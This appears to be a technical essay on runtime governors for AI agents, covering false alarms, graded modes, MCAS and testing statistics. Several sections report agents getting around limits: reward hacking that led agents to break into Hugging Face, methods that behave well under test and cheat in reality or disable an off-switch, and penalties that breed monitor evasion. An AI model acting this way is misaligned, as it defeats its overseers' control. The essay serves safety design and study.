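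| Dangerous actions detected | Harmless actions flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1 in 102 |
| 100% | 1% | 1 in 101 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1 in 11 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 1 in 2 |

Catching every dangerous action would hardly improve the ratio, whereas flagging fewer harmless actions improves it greatly.

An operator who spent one minute on each alarm would need 168 hours to find the 99 dangerous actions. Few people would keep that up. They are more likely to approve alarms without reading them or to raise the threshold until the alarms become bearable. Bostrom similarly expected that developers might grow impatient with tripwires that repeatedly held up their work. Raising the threshold usually delays the real alarms too. If operators keep raising it, the governor eventually responds only when harm is seconds away and nothing short of a full stop would help. It then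 works as an on/off switch, although the company may still describe it as a graded limit.

Milder responses make false alarms easier to tolerate. If every false alarm in the example stopped the agent for ten minutes, the agent would lose about 1,670 hours of work per million actions. If each one delayed the next command by five seconds, it would lose 14 hours. The governor could use the delay to run a slower, more accurate check, and stop the agent only if that check also found danger. This works only if the action can safely wait, which was not the case during the one-second pause in Uber's test car.

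The designer can also work out when a single alarm justifies a stop. With 101 false alarms for every real one, stopping the agent is worthwhile only if it would prevent at least 101 times as much harm as a needless stop causes. Deleting the only copy of a customer database easily exceeds that threshold, but restarting a web server at a busy time probably does not. The same detector can therefore trigger a stop for one command and a short delay for another.

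### When no action satisfies every limit

Suppose the disk on one of the company's servers is almost full. One limit requires the agent to keep some space free. Others forbid it from deleting logs, buying more storage or pausing the database that is filling the disk. Each limit is sensible, but together they leave the agent with no permitted action, and waiting breaks the first limit.

Adding checks can have a similar effect even if they never contradict each other. RiskGate, like many filters, allows an action only if every check allows it. If each of ten independent checks wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless actions, together they block 9.6 percent. The team responsible for each check would see a false alarm rate of only 1 percent.

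Marín and Chaudhary prove that RiskGate's controller always has a permitted move, but only because they count stopping the agent as one. They call the theorem "deliberately weak" and do not claim that the agent can always keep working within its limits. In the disk example, stopping the agent would not help, because the database would keep writing until the disk was full.

The designer therefore has to rank the limits in advance, as with conflicting governors. For example, the company might let the agent exceed its storage budget by 20 dollars in an emergency but never let it delete logs. The designer can use the method for building a shield to search for conflicts between limits before the agent starts work.

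### Modes between normal work and a stop

A governor is less likely to become an on/off switch if it has several useful settings. Factory robots traditionally work inside rigid barriers. ARM Institute's *adaptive guarding* describes a project on mobile robots whose safety zones change with the robot's position, speed and direction. A slow robot could work closer to people than a fast one, because it needs less room to stop.

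In *Managed Autonomy at Runtime*, Ramaswamy and Wang (2026) apply a similar idea to an agent's permissions. Their system has five gears, including ones for observing, suggesting, planning and executing. It changes what the agent may do at runtime and moves to a fallback when certain events occur. A second layer above the gears has four states (stable, meta, assisted and regulated) and governs how much autonomy the agent has overall. Ramaswamy and Wang prove that, for a single agent, the system eventually settles and its fallbacks are complete. They also prove that several robots will not collide if the paper's assumptions hold.

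They tested the system on a simulated assembly cell with three robot arms, using fault sizes based on measurements by the US standards agency NIST. Over 10,000 simulated episodes, it detected 99.6 percent of anomalies, compared with 2.1 percent for a single-agent system, and detected them 3.5 times faster. The single-agent system was an easy baseline to beat because it missed almost every fault. These figures also measure fault detection, but the argument for gears depends more on how much useful work the cell can do in a lower gear.

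For the server agent, an engineer might define five modes based on a risk score from 0 to 100:

| Mode | Starts when the score reaches | Ends when the score falls to | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | – | – | Anything the task permits |
| Slow | 40 | 25 | The same commands at a quarter of the usual rate |
| Reversible | 60 | 45 | Only commands that it can undo |
| Advisory | 80 | 65 | Read files and suggest commands for a person to run |
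| Stopped | 95 | A person restarts it | Nothing |

A false alarm that raises the score from 20 to 45 now only slows the agent. The gap between the thresholds for starting and ending a restriction provides hysteresis. The score must be able to fall while the agent is in a restricted mode. If only successful commands could lower it, an agent in advisory mode would stay there permanently.

Each mode also needs a fallback that the engineer has tested from the states the agent reaches, such as halfway through moving a database. *ADF-EA* (2026) presents a system that checks an agent's commands before sending them and lets the agent retry in permitted ways. In one test, the agent had to turn off the light, close the door and lock it when leaving a room. The system rejected 58 requests from one language model and 62 from another without reducing the number of feasible tasks the models completed.

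In five runs of a second test, set in a simulated home, a command had no effect. Each time, the agent made a permitted retry, checked that it had worked and finished the task. When the agent had no permitted way to continue, it sent a forbidden command in all five runs without the system and in none with it. The sample is small, but it shows that an agent can still recover from a fault under a strict filter. The retries still need a limit, and the governor should stop intervening if it is causing the failures, as in Veronique Ziegler's backoff experiment.

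### When a switch is the better choice

More modes mean more thresholds to tune and more ways to fail. A switch that revokes the server agent's password after 1,000 commands in a minute has one measured variable, one threshold and one effect. An engineer can test it in an afternoon by sending 1,000 harmless commands. The switch also needs no model of the agent. Brian Clegg, a reviewer quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, thought Bostrom had given too little attention to the basic ways of shutting an AI down.

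A plain stop is the right response when stopping is safe and restarting is quick and easy. The University of York's *Handling change during operation* describes a robot in a manufacturing cell that suspends all movement whenever something unexpected happens. The rules did not prevent every hazard, but they were so restrictive that none could injure the operator. However, the stops lost time, and returning the cell to the correct state took much longer after some than after others. A plain stop suits an agent that only reads logs and writes reports even better, since a late report harms nobody.

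Some switches start a recovery instead of a stop. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, saved the F-16 student pilot who passed out over Arizona. Shapiro explains in *Point of Recovery* that the system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it makes a full correction, never a partial one, by rolling the aircraft upright and climbing at five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot.

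The system has three requirements, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm, which includes never putting the aircraft or pilot in a dangerous situation.
2. Do not interfere with low flying, combat or close formation.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it ranks last among its priorities. Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground deliberately, so a governor that pushed the aircraft upwards harder as it descended would obstruct normal flying. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system therefore commands its manoeuvre at the last instant. Waiting also reduces false alarms, because a prediction a few seconds ahead is more reliable than one a minute ahead. The pilot can override the system, but has less reason to if it rarely interferes.

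Auto GCAS has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014, by Lockheed Martin's count. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 75 percent of F-16 fatalities come from flying into the ground, and the system can prevent 98 percent of these crashes. Before the Air Force adopted it, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If those recoveries were representative and independent, the true failure rate is probably below 0.2 percent.

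Auto GCAS and a governor that operators have loosened both act at the last moment, but Auto GCAS was designed to do so. Its engineers knew how an F-16 responds to its controls, had a map of the ground and had tested the recovery many times. An engineer could build a similar switch for the server agent's database moves. The switch would let the agent work undisturbed until barely enough time and budget remained to restore the original database, then take over and restore it. Before relying on the switch, the engineer would have to test the restoration from every stage of the move and measure the longest time it could take.

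## How a learning agent responds to being limited

Unlike a steam engine, an AI agent might adjust its behaviour to get around its governor, because it chooses actions for their results and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward. If a limit gets in the way of a good result, both processes favour behaviour that avoids the limit. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which uses causal diagrams to identify agents, makes the related point that an agent whose decisions a person can override generally does worse if it ignores how the overriding works.

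### The nearest unblocked strategy

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, argues that when designers forbid a bad plan but leave the goal behind it unchanged, the AI's next-best plan is often the most similar one that the ban does not cover. In the article's main example, programmers build an AI to make people happy, and it eventually plans to give them heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it plans to use cocaine. They penalise every known drug, so it considers inventing a new one. Each patch works until the AI becomes capable enough to think of more options.

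Greater ability helps with almost any goal, so Yudkowsky (2016), in *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement*, expects an advanced AI to look for ways past a simple block on self-improvement unless its designers remove the incentive.

Under Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, an advanced AI should be designed so that it never comes into conflict with its human operators. Designers should ask how to build an AI whose goals favor having an off-switch before they ask how to guard the switch. They should still add barriers, but only as a backup, just as engineers give a nuclear plant a containment shell even though they design the plant so that the core won't melt. A filter on an agent's commands would be such a barrier, and if the agent regularly tries to get past it, something has already gone wrong.

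Nobody knows how to satisfy this principle fully. Arbital explains that an AI that values having an off-switch may still prefer that nobody press it. If designers make it value being switched off whenever people want that, it may try to influence what people want.

In a comment on the first article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that sensible developers would never build an AI that maximises a fixed goal minus a list of penalties, because that design is hopeless for many reasons. The reply was that other designs would probably also end up searching internally for the best option. Both sides expect patches to fail on a system that searches this way, so they disagree mostly about how future systems will work.

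### What the argument assumes

The argument applies to an agent that keeps pursuing a blocked result, can learn what triggers the limit, and has another way to get the result. The last condition fails in simple settings. If designers bar a tic-tac-toe program from playing in the centre, they can check every other square and confirm that none is equivalent, but they cannot check everything an agent with a command line might do.

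An agent can work around limits without having a long-term goal. A comment on the post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives the example of Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program for devising strategies in a naval wargame. Several times, when rule changes blocked its strategies, it found similar ones that the new rules allowed. An agent would have to plan further ahead to disable a governor in order to make future tasks easier. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* raises a concern about AIs that have at least some long-term goals, even if they also care about following rules.

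Current language-model agents can often learn what triggers a limit from error messages, and many have enough tools to try something else. They vary in how persistently they pursue a blocked result. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a guardrail that their own company develops. In the 31 cases where an agent revised its plan after a block, it never switched to another unsafe call. This is reassuring, but it is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 9 percent, and developers have since released much stronger models.

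*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes a more worrying case. Agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. One suggested explanation is that training taught the model to seek high scores by any route. The agents' goal was only to do well on one test, so an agent can cross a serious boundary without a long-term plan.

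### A cap on transfers

A limit can miss the harm it was meant to prevent. In an example from Marín and Chaudhary's RiskGate paper, a governor blocks any bank transfer above $5,000, but five transfers of $4,800 each pass the check and move $24,000. The agent may split the payment without intending to deceive anyone, because it has a $24,000 bill to pay and an error message that gives the maximum transfer.

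A cumulative limit of $5,000 in any 24 hours closes this gap, because the second transfer would bring the total to $9,600. But it allows up to $150,000 in 30 days, and it covers only the accounts and types of payment that the governor counts. It also prevents the company from paying two genuine $4,800 invoices on the same day. The designer can add a monthly limit and count every way money leaves the company, but each addition will probably block some legitimate payments.

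The cumulative limit works better because it measures what the company cares about, the total money sent, whatever the agent's reasons. A stricter approach permits only payments that match an approved invoice. Arbital recommends listing permitted strategies in general, because the designer then doesn't have to anticipate every bad one. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* discusses whether an AI could instead learn from many examples which restrictions people would add next. The post doesn't resolve whether the AI would just learn to manipulate the people who supply the examples.

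### How interruptions enter learning

An agent can also learn to avoid a limit without understanding it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going out for a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would prefer it to go out.

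Whether this bias arises depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both estimate the long-run value of each action in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning target = reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa target = reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Suppose γ, the weight on future rewards, is 0.9 and a robot gets no immediate reward for entering a room. The best action inside is worth 10, but half the time an operator forces the robot to stop, which is worth 0. Q-learning values entering the room at 9 because its update always uses the value of the best next action. Sarsa's update uses the action actually taken, including forced stops, so its estimate averages 4.5. If staying outside is worth 6, the Q-learning robot goes in and the Sarsa robot stays out.

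Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if it eventually behaves as though nobody will interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property and Sarsa does not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change to its learning update, which then uses the action its own policy would have chosen instead of the one forced by an interruption.

The proof holds only if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, so an interruption cannot always take effect. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, an interruption at step t fails with probability c/ln t, where c is at most 1. With c at 1, about 7 percent of interruptions would still fail after a million steps, which is too high for an emergency stop. A smaller c makes failures rarer but slows the exploration that the proof depends on.

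*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compares four learning methods in a small artificial task. The agent could work in a simulation or in reality, and because of a flaw in the reward, cheating scored one point more than honest work in both. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first tested its policy in the simulation and stopped the real task if the policy cheated there. The table shows what each method learned in all 100 of its runs.

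| Learning method | Learned behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Tries to cheat in reality, and the supervisor stops it | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa, which leaves out forced actions | Same as Q-learning | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa, which includes them | Cheats in the simulation, where nobody intervenes | 1 |
| Evolution strategies, which keep whichever policies earn most | Behaves well in the test and cheats in reality | 3 |

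Working honestly in reality would have earned a reward of 2. The two methods that ignored the supervisor earned the least, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably the best for safety because their repeated attempts reveal the flaw in the reward. The method that maximised reward directly learned to hide that flaw.

Ignoring interventions can also be harmful. In another task, whisky made the agent's later moves partly random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it because they ignored its effect on their future actions, just as they ignored interruptions. The other two methods avoided the whisky, but in a separate task they disabled their own off-switch.

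Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether all methods that adjust a policy directly could easily be made safely interruptible. This matters for language models because developers usually train them with such methods, including PPO. Langlois and Everitt did not test PPO, but it also strengthens whatever behavior earned reward during training, so a designer should expect it to adapt to interventions that affect the reward.

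### Training behind a filter

A filter that corrects unsafe actions during training can hide their consequences from the agent. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained simulated robots to reach their goals without colliding, while a filter corrected every dangerous movement. When they removed the filter from robots trained with a common learning algorithm, 98 percent of the test runs ended in a collision.

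They identify two causes. If a robot proposes to drive into a wall and the filter turns it aside, the learning algorithm may credit the dangerous proposal with the safe result. The filter also keeps robots away from near-collisions, so they never learn how to escape them.

Gadipudi and colleagues therefore trained the robots on the corrected actions instead of the proposed ones. They also generated artificial near-collisions and taught the robots to copy the filter's response. After this training, robots that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 runs without a filter. Robots that observed the whole scene still collided in up to 8.3 percent of runs in the hardest setting. The filter was removed to save time, because a joint filter for 20 robots took 16.9 milliseconds per decision, a third of the time available.

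Training an agent behind a safety filter need not reduce its performance if the filter stays on. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* for a perfect filter, which changes an action only when it would take the system out of the safe set. Given enough training, the agent and filter together earn as much reward as the best agent that never breaks a limit. In two simulated driving tasks, a filter that checked each action by simulating what would follow prevented every violation, and the agent did at least as well as agents trained without a filter. A learned approximation of the perfect filter allowed some violations.

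Other experiments support using the same filter in training and deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robots learning tactics that avoid needless corrections. In *FAITH* (2026), robots performed worse and were slightly less safe when their training did not account for the filter's effects. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent may come to depend on its filter, but does not consider this a problem if the filter stays in use.

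It is dangerous for the server company to relax a governor just because the agent has gone a year without an accident. That record reflects both the agent and the governor. If the governor has been correcting bad commands without anyone noticing, the agent may still propose them as often as it did on the first day, so the company should record the commands the agent proposes as well as the ones that run.

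### Penalising the agent for triggering a limit

One way to stop an agent from relying on its governor is to subtract a penalty from its reward whenever the governor intervenes, as Fang and colleagues recommended for the action governor. The reward then reflects the otherwise hidden downside of relying on the governor, but the penalty also gives the agent a reason to avoid detection.

Wong and colleagues trained a small language model with monitors that flagged cheating, and found that stronger or more frequent penalties reduced cheating more but also led to evasion more often. The risk of evasion depends on whether the governor uses an exact rule or a learned monitor. An exact rule, like the airline gate that reads the booking from the database, leaves the agent little to exploit if the agent cannot change the record. A learned monitor makes mistakes, and training against it rewards behaviour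 that it wrongly allows.

The size of the penalty matters too. In *RLVP* (2026), agents trained only on penalties stopped completing tasks, because doing nothing was the surest way to avoid a penalty. The paper recommends keeping the reward for finishing the task as the main signal and adding credit for meeting each requirement. *Res-HIL* (2026), which trains robots to handle objects with human help, penalises the few steps before a person intervenes, the last one most heavily. It does this only for the first few interventions in each attempt, so that the penalties do not outweigh the reward for success.

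*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) uses a governor's decisions in training without subtracting a penalty. In one version, an agent attempts each task several times, and the developer trains it only on the attempts that succeeded without a call the governor would deny. This avoids choosing a penalty size, but it still favours violations that the governor misses. A developer who uses a learned monitor to penalise or filter attempts should therefore keep a different check that isn't used in training.

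### Whether a simple governor can control a complex agent

A governor may be too simple for its job even if the agent never tries to avoid it. In the 1950s, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, stated the law of requisite variety: a regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances that require different responses. Suppose 12 kinds of fault can occur, and the same response to two different faults always gives two different results. A regulator with three responses can reduce the 12 possible results to four at best. A regulator needs 12 responses to get the same result every time.

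An agent with a command line can cause far more than 12 kinds of trouble, so the law seems to rule out a simple governor. *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* similarly argues that an advanced AI's hardware could never fully measure or model its interactions with a more complicated world.

Beren Millidge takes the opposite view in *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*, pointing out that thermostats and PID loops regulate systems far more complex than themselves. A thermostat can respond to an open window, a cold night and a broken pane in the same way, by adding heat, because all three lower the temperature.

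The two claims are compatible because Ashby's law concerns the number of disturbances that need different responses, whereas Millidge's examples concern the complexity of the system that produces those disturbances. A thermostat connected only to a heater cannot cool a room in a heatwave. Similarly, a spending governor can hold the server agent to a daily total without information about why the agent spends money, but it cannot prevent a data leak. No single number measures "harm", so a governor against harm in general would need many sensors and responses.

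The thermostat comparison also leaves out adaptation. Unlike the weather, a learning agent may respond to its governor by shifting towards behaviour that keeps the governor's readings normal. One remedy is to give the governor more responses. Giving the agent narrow tools takes less effort, because it reduces the range of behaviour the governor must handle and makes the agent's actions easier to predict.

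### Protecting the governor and removing reasons to resist it

A governor should run where the agent cannot change it. The server agent routinely edits configuration files, so the company should keep the governor's code and thresholds in a separate system that only authorised people can change. The governor should take its readings from independent sources, such as the cloud provider's bill, rather than from the agent's own notes. If a program adjusts the thresholds using records of the agent's behaviour, the agent can indirectly influence the thresholds, which is another reason for a person to set the upper bound.

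These precautions limit what a resisting agent could achieve. The company can also give it less reason to resist by changing what it rewards. Suppose finishing a task earns 1 and stopping at a block earns 0. An agent that maximises this reward should try any workaround with some chance of success. If it earned 0.8 for stopping and reporting the block, a workaround would have to succeed more than 80 percent of the time to be worth trying.

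But the same reward could encourage the agent to provoke a block whenever it put its chance of finishing a task below 80 percent. Orseau and Armstrong wanted to prevent agents from either seeking or avoiding interruptions. They describe an earlier proposal by Armstrong to give the agent a compensatory reward that cancels the effect of an interruption. In the warehouse, the robot would receive a reward of 1 for each trip that rain cut short, so going outside would again be worth more than sorting. The right compensation is easy to calculate for a box, but nobody knows exactly how much reward an interrupted software project would have earned.

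Graded limits also help. An agent that requests 400 servers and gets them over seven steps has less to gain by resisting than one whose request is refused.

An agent should still take some limits into account. If the company shuts the server agent down at 2 a.m. every night, the agent should avoid starting a database move at 1:55. Orseau and Armstrong note that scheduled interruptions like this may need a completely different solution, because the agent has to prepare for the stop without trying to prevent it.

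## Testing a governor and judging one that is already built

People who judge a governor usually did not build it. They have its documents, some test results and a machine that seems to work. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the software behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, is a useful case because investigators have published what it measured, how far it could move the aircraft's controls and how Boeing tested it.

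### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous model, mounted higher and further forward. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), these engines made the control column feel lighter near a stall than the rules allow. MCAS corrected this by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when the angle of attack passed a threshold. It acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. It moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so its largest movement, 2.5 degrees, took about nine seconds.

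The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On October 29, 2018, the sensor it was using on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the other. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) records more than 20 automatic nose-down commands in about six minutes. The pilots countered them with the trim switches on their control wheels but did not fully counter the last few. All 189 people on board died. On March 10, 2019, the sensors on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 differed by 59 degrees, and 157 people died.

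When the pilots corrected the trim and released the switch, MCAS reset, and if the reading was still high, it issued another command five seconds later. Each command moved the stabilizer a set amount from its current position, so MCAS had a limit on each intervention but none on the total.

Boeing had also raised the limit on each intervention, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. MCAS could originally move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near stalls at low speed, Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees and let MCAS act at lower speeds. The stabilizer could move at most 4.2 degrees nose-down. Reaching that point would have taken seven uncorrected commands under the old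 limit and two under the new one.

### What the hazard assessment left out

Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". In doing so, it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond at once. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had expected a correct response within three seconds and had never considered repeated activations in its simulator tests.

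The Indonesian investigators also concluded that the simulator tests never let MCAS reach its full 2.5 degrees, but Boeing told the NTSB that its pilots had tested a movement to full authority and repeated the assessment after the March 2016 change. Even by Boeing's account, its engineers moved the simulated stabilizer directly instead of simulating the faulty sensor that would cause the movement. The test pilots therefore never faced the fault's other effects, which included a shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

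Boeing had some evidence that its assumption about pilots was unsafe. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing repeatedly cited this result in internal documents but never gave it to the FAA. In June 2016, a Boeing employee wrote that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the stabilizer far out of position, but did not otherwise consider this a safety issue.

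### How Boeing changed MCAS

The FAA grounded the aircraft in March 2019 and let it return to service in November 2020. Three of the FAA's findings concerned the design of MCAS.

| FAA finding | Redesign |
|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could activate MCAS. | MCAS compares both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it switches off for the rest of the flight. |
| MCAS could act again each time the pilots used the trim switch. | MCAS acts once each time the angle of attack rises past the threshold. It cannot act again until the angle has fallen well below it. |
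| Each command moved the stabilizer a fixed amount, whatever its position, until the pilots could not raise the nose with the column alone. | MCAS stops at a position that leaves the pilots enough control with the column alone. |

Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree but not which one is wrong, so the new MCAS switches off when the disagreement is large. That is acceptable because airliners rarely fly near a stall, but it would be a poor choice for a governor that an agent needs all the time. When the disagreement is smaller, MCAS uses the median of the two current readings and the last value it used. If the sensors read 4 and 9 degrees and the last value was 5, it uses 5. A sensor that swings back and forth slightly therefore has little effect.

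The second change also limits MCAS's total nose-down movement during one episode to 2.5 degrees, even if pilots interrupt it and it resumes. The third change limits the stabilizer's position as well as its movement, so that pilots can still recover. The FAA also required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system.

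### Questions for any governor

Suppose the server company buys a governor that halves the agent's hourly allowance of commands whenever more than 5 percent of customers' requests fail. The governor reads the failure rate from a monitoring program every five minutes. The company can ask the same questions about this governor that would have exposed the faults in MCAS.

**What does the governor measure, and what happens when the measurement is wrong?** If the monitoring program's reported rate of failed requests freezes at 6 percent, the governor will keep cutting the allowance of an agent that is working well, and if it freezes at 1 percent, the governor will do nothing during an outage. The company should look for a second, independent count of failed requests and a tested response for when the counts differ.

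**What is the most the governor can do in one intervention, and in many?** Each cut halves the allowance, so five cuts leave about 3 percent. A minimum allowance would limit the total reduction, and a rule of one cut per incident would stop a single bad reading from causing all five.

**Who can override it, and what happens afterwards?** An override should hold until the fault is gone. Otherwise, if an engineer restores the allowance while the program is still frozen, the governor will cut it again five minutes later. The override must also be easy to find. Pilots could disable MCAS with two cutout switches, and the crew of the same Lion Air aircraft did so on its previous flight and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had already built a safer version for a military tanker, the KC-46, which used at least two sensors, acted once per activation and had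 limited power. Pilots could stop it by pulling back on the column.

**What has changed since somebody approved it?** On March 30, 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved the redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The House committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it. Boeing maintains that it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS and described it as new. The server company should compare the governor's present settings with those in the original assessment, and repeat the assessment after any change to the model, tools, thresholds or sensors.

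### Four versions of the same test

These questions can expose a missing limit, but only tests can measure how much a governor helps. An engineer should run the same tasks, from the same starting state and with the same version of the model, under four conditions:

- With no governor, to measure how capable and how dangerous the agent is by itself.
- With the governor.
- With a fixed, weak governor that always makes the same mild correction. The engineer sets its threshold so that it intervenes on the same share of steps as the real one. If it does equally well, the real governor's graded feedback adds nothing.
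- With a rule that can only stop the agent. If it does equally well, the company should probably use it, because it is simpler.

Ziegler's backoff experiment included a matched comparison, and the ReGuard study included a guardrail that could only stop. Ungoverned runs may do real damage, so the engineer should run them on a copy of the servers.

The engineer then repeats the runs with faults in the governor's own loop. Sensors can freeze, read too high by a constant amount or drift slowly. Reports can arrive with two or four times the usual delay, which tests whether the gain leaves as much margin for delay as the designer calculated. False alarms can interrupt harmless commands at several rates, which shows whether the agent's allowance recovers between them.

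The engineer should introduce each fault at its source. For example, a false figure should be entered in the monitoring program rather than sent only to the governor, so that it also misleads the agent and the staff who rely on that program. Each fault should last long enough for the governor to act many times, and the operators on duty should not know it is coming.

### Reading the results

Suppose the company runs 500 tasks under each condition and gets these invented results:

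| Condition | Completed within every limit | Tasks with a violation | Steps with an intervention | Median steps to recover from a fault | Tasks harmed by an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No governor | 350 | 60 | 0% | 12 | 0 |
| Governor | 376 | 6 | 5% | 3 | 8 |
| Fixed weak governor | 355 | 35 | 5% | 9 | 6 |
| Stop-only rule | 208 | 4 | 2% | Needs a person | 150 |

Only tasks that the agent completed within the limits should count as successes. Otherwise, the ungoverned agent might finish 400 tasks, 50 of them by breaking a rule, and look better than the governed one.

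The stop-only rule had the fewest violations, although the difference between 4 and 6 could easily be chance. The agent also completed little more than half as many tasks under that rule as under the governor. An agent that did nothing would have no violations, so the company should also report how often the agent proposed something forbidden. If it never did, the governor was not tested.

The two governors intervened equally often, but the fixed one allowed almost six times as many violations. The intervention rate therefore doesn't measure how well a governor works. It also depends on the agent. The same governor might intervene on 5 percent of a strong agent's steps and 30 percent of a weak one's, and be right every time. A low rate may mean that the agent is safe or that the governor is missing the danger. To find out, the engineer can review a random sample of interventions and a sample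 of the steps that the governor left alone.

Average recovery times can mislead because they leave out runs that never recover. If 90 runs recover in two steps and ten never do, the average recovery time is two steps. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, propose reporting the share of runs that recover within one, three, five and ten steps. In this example, the share would be 90 percent at three steps and would stay there at five and ten. They also define control lag as the number of steps from when a problem is detected to when a correction reaches the model. They have not yet measured either quantity.

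The harm that interventions cause is the hardest number to measure. Counting the tasks that the agent completed alone but failed with the governor can overstate it, because agents give different results on identical runs. If an agent has an 80 percent chance of completing each task, then in two ungoverned runs it will succeed the first time and fail the second on about 16 percent of tasks. In 500 tasks, that is about 80 failures that could be mistaken for harm from a governor. Running the ungoverned agent twice measures this background variation. The engineer should also read the logs, because an intervention can do damage outside the task, such as stopping another team's backup.

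### How many clean runs are enough

A run of tests without a violation supports a weaker claim than most people expect. If p is the true rate of violations, the chance of none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a violation, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. A governor with that failure rate would pass the test 5 percent of the time. If the server agent does 200 tasks a day, the result is consistent with a violation about every five days.

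One violation raises the number of trials needed to support the same limit of 1 in 1,000 to about 4,750, and a second raises it to about 6,300. If the engineer repairs the governor after a violation, the count has to start again, because the earlier trials tested a different governor. Testing many versions also creates a bias. If 20 versions all have a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one will pass 3,000 trials without a violation is 64 percent.

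The calculation also assumes independent trials. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 30 scenarios with 100 runs each. If every run of a scenario ends the same way, the engineer has only 30 independent trials, which support a limit of about 1 in 10. If the runs of a scenario are partly correlated, a common approximation divides the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 275 independent trials, and the limit is about 1 in 90. Adding new scenarios therefore lowers the limit much more than repeating existing ones.

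This method is impractical for showing that a rate is very low. Supporting a limit of one in a million takes three million clean trials, or almost six years on one machine at a minute per trial. Fault injection can partly get around this. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 tasks, and 300 independent tests with a failed sensor cause no harm. The harm rate given a failure is then below about 1 in 100, so the rate of harm from that cause is below about 1 in 10 million.

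Ordinary test flights would have been very unlikely to expose the fault in MCAS. By Boeing's count, 737s had 25 stall warnings during or shortly after take-off in over 240 million flight hours, or about one per ten million hours, mostly because of failed angle-of-attack sensors. A simulator could have produced the same failure in its first minute. But a risk estimate based on injected faults covers only the faults that somebody thought to inject, and it needs a reliable estimate of how often each one occurs.

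### Disclosing the software around the model

A company's test results for its own agent may not apply to anybody else's, even if both agents use the same model. Zhang and colleagues argued in May 2026 that scores on long tasks mean little without a description of the harness, the software that builds the model's context, runs its tools, checks its output and decides when to retry or stop. A governor on the agent's actions is part of the harness.

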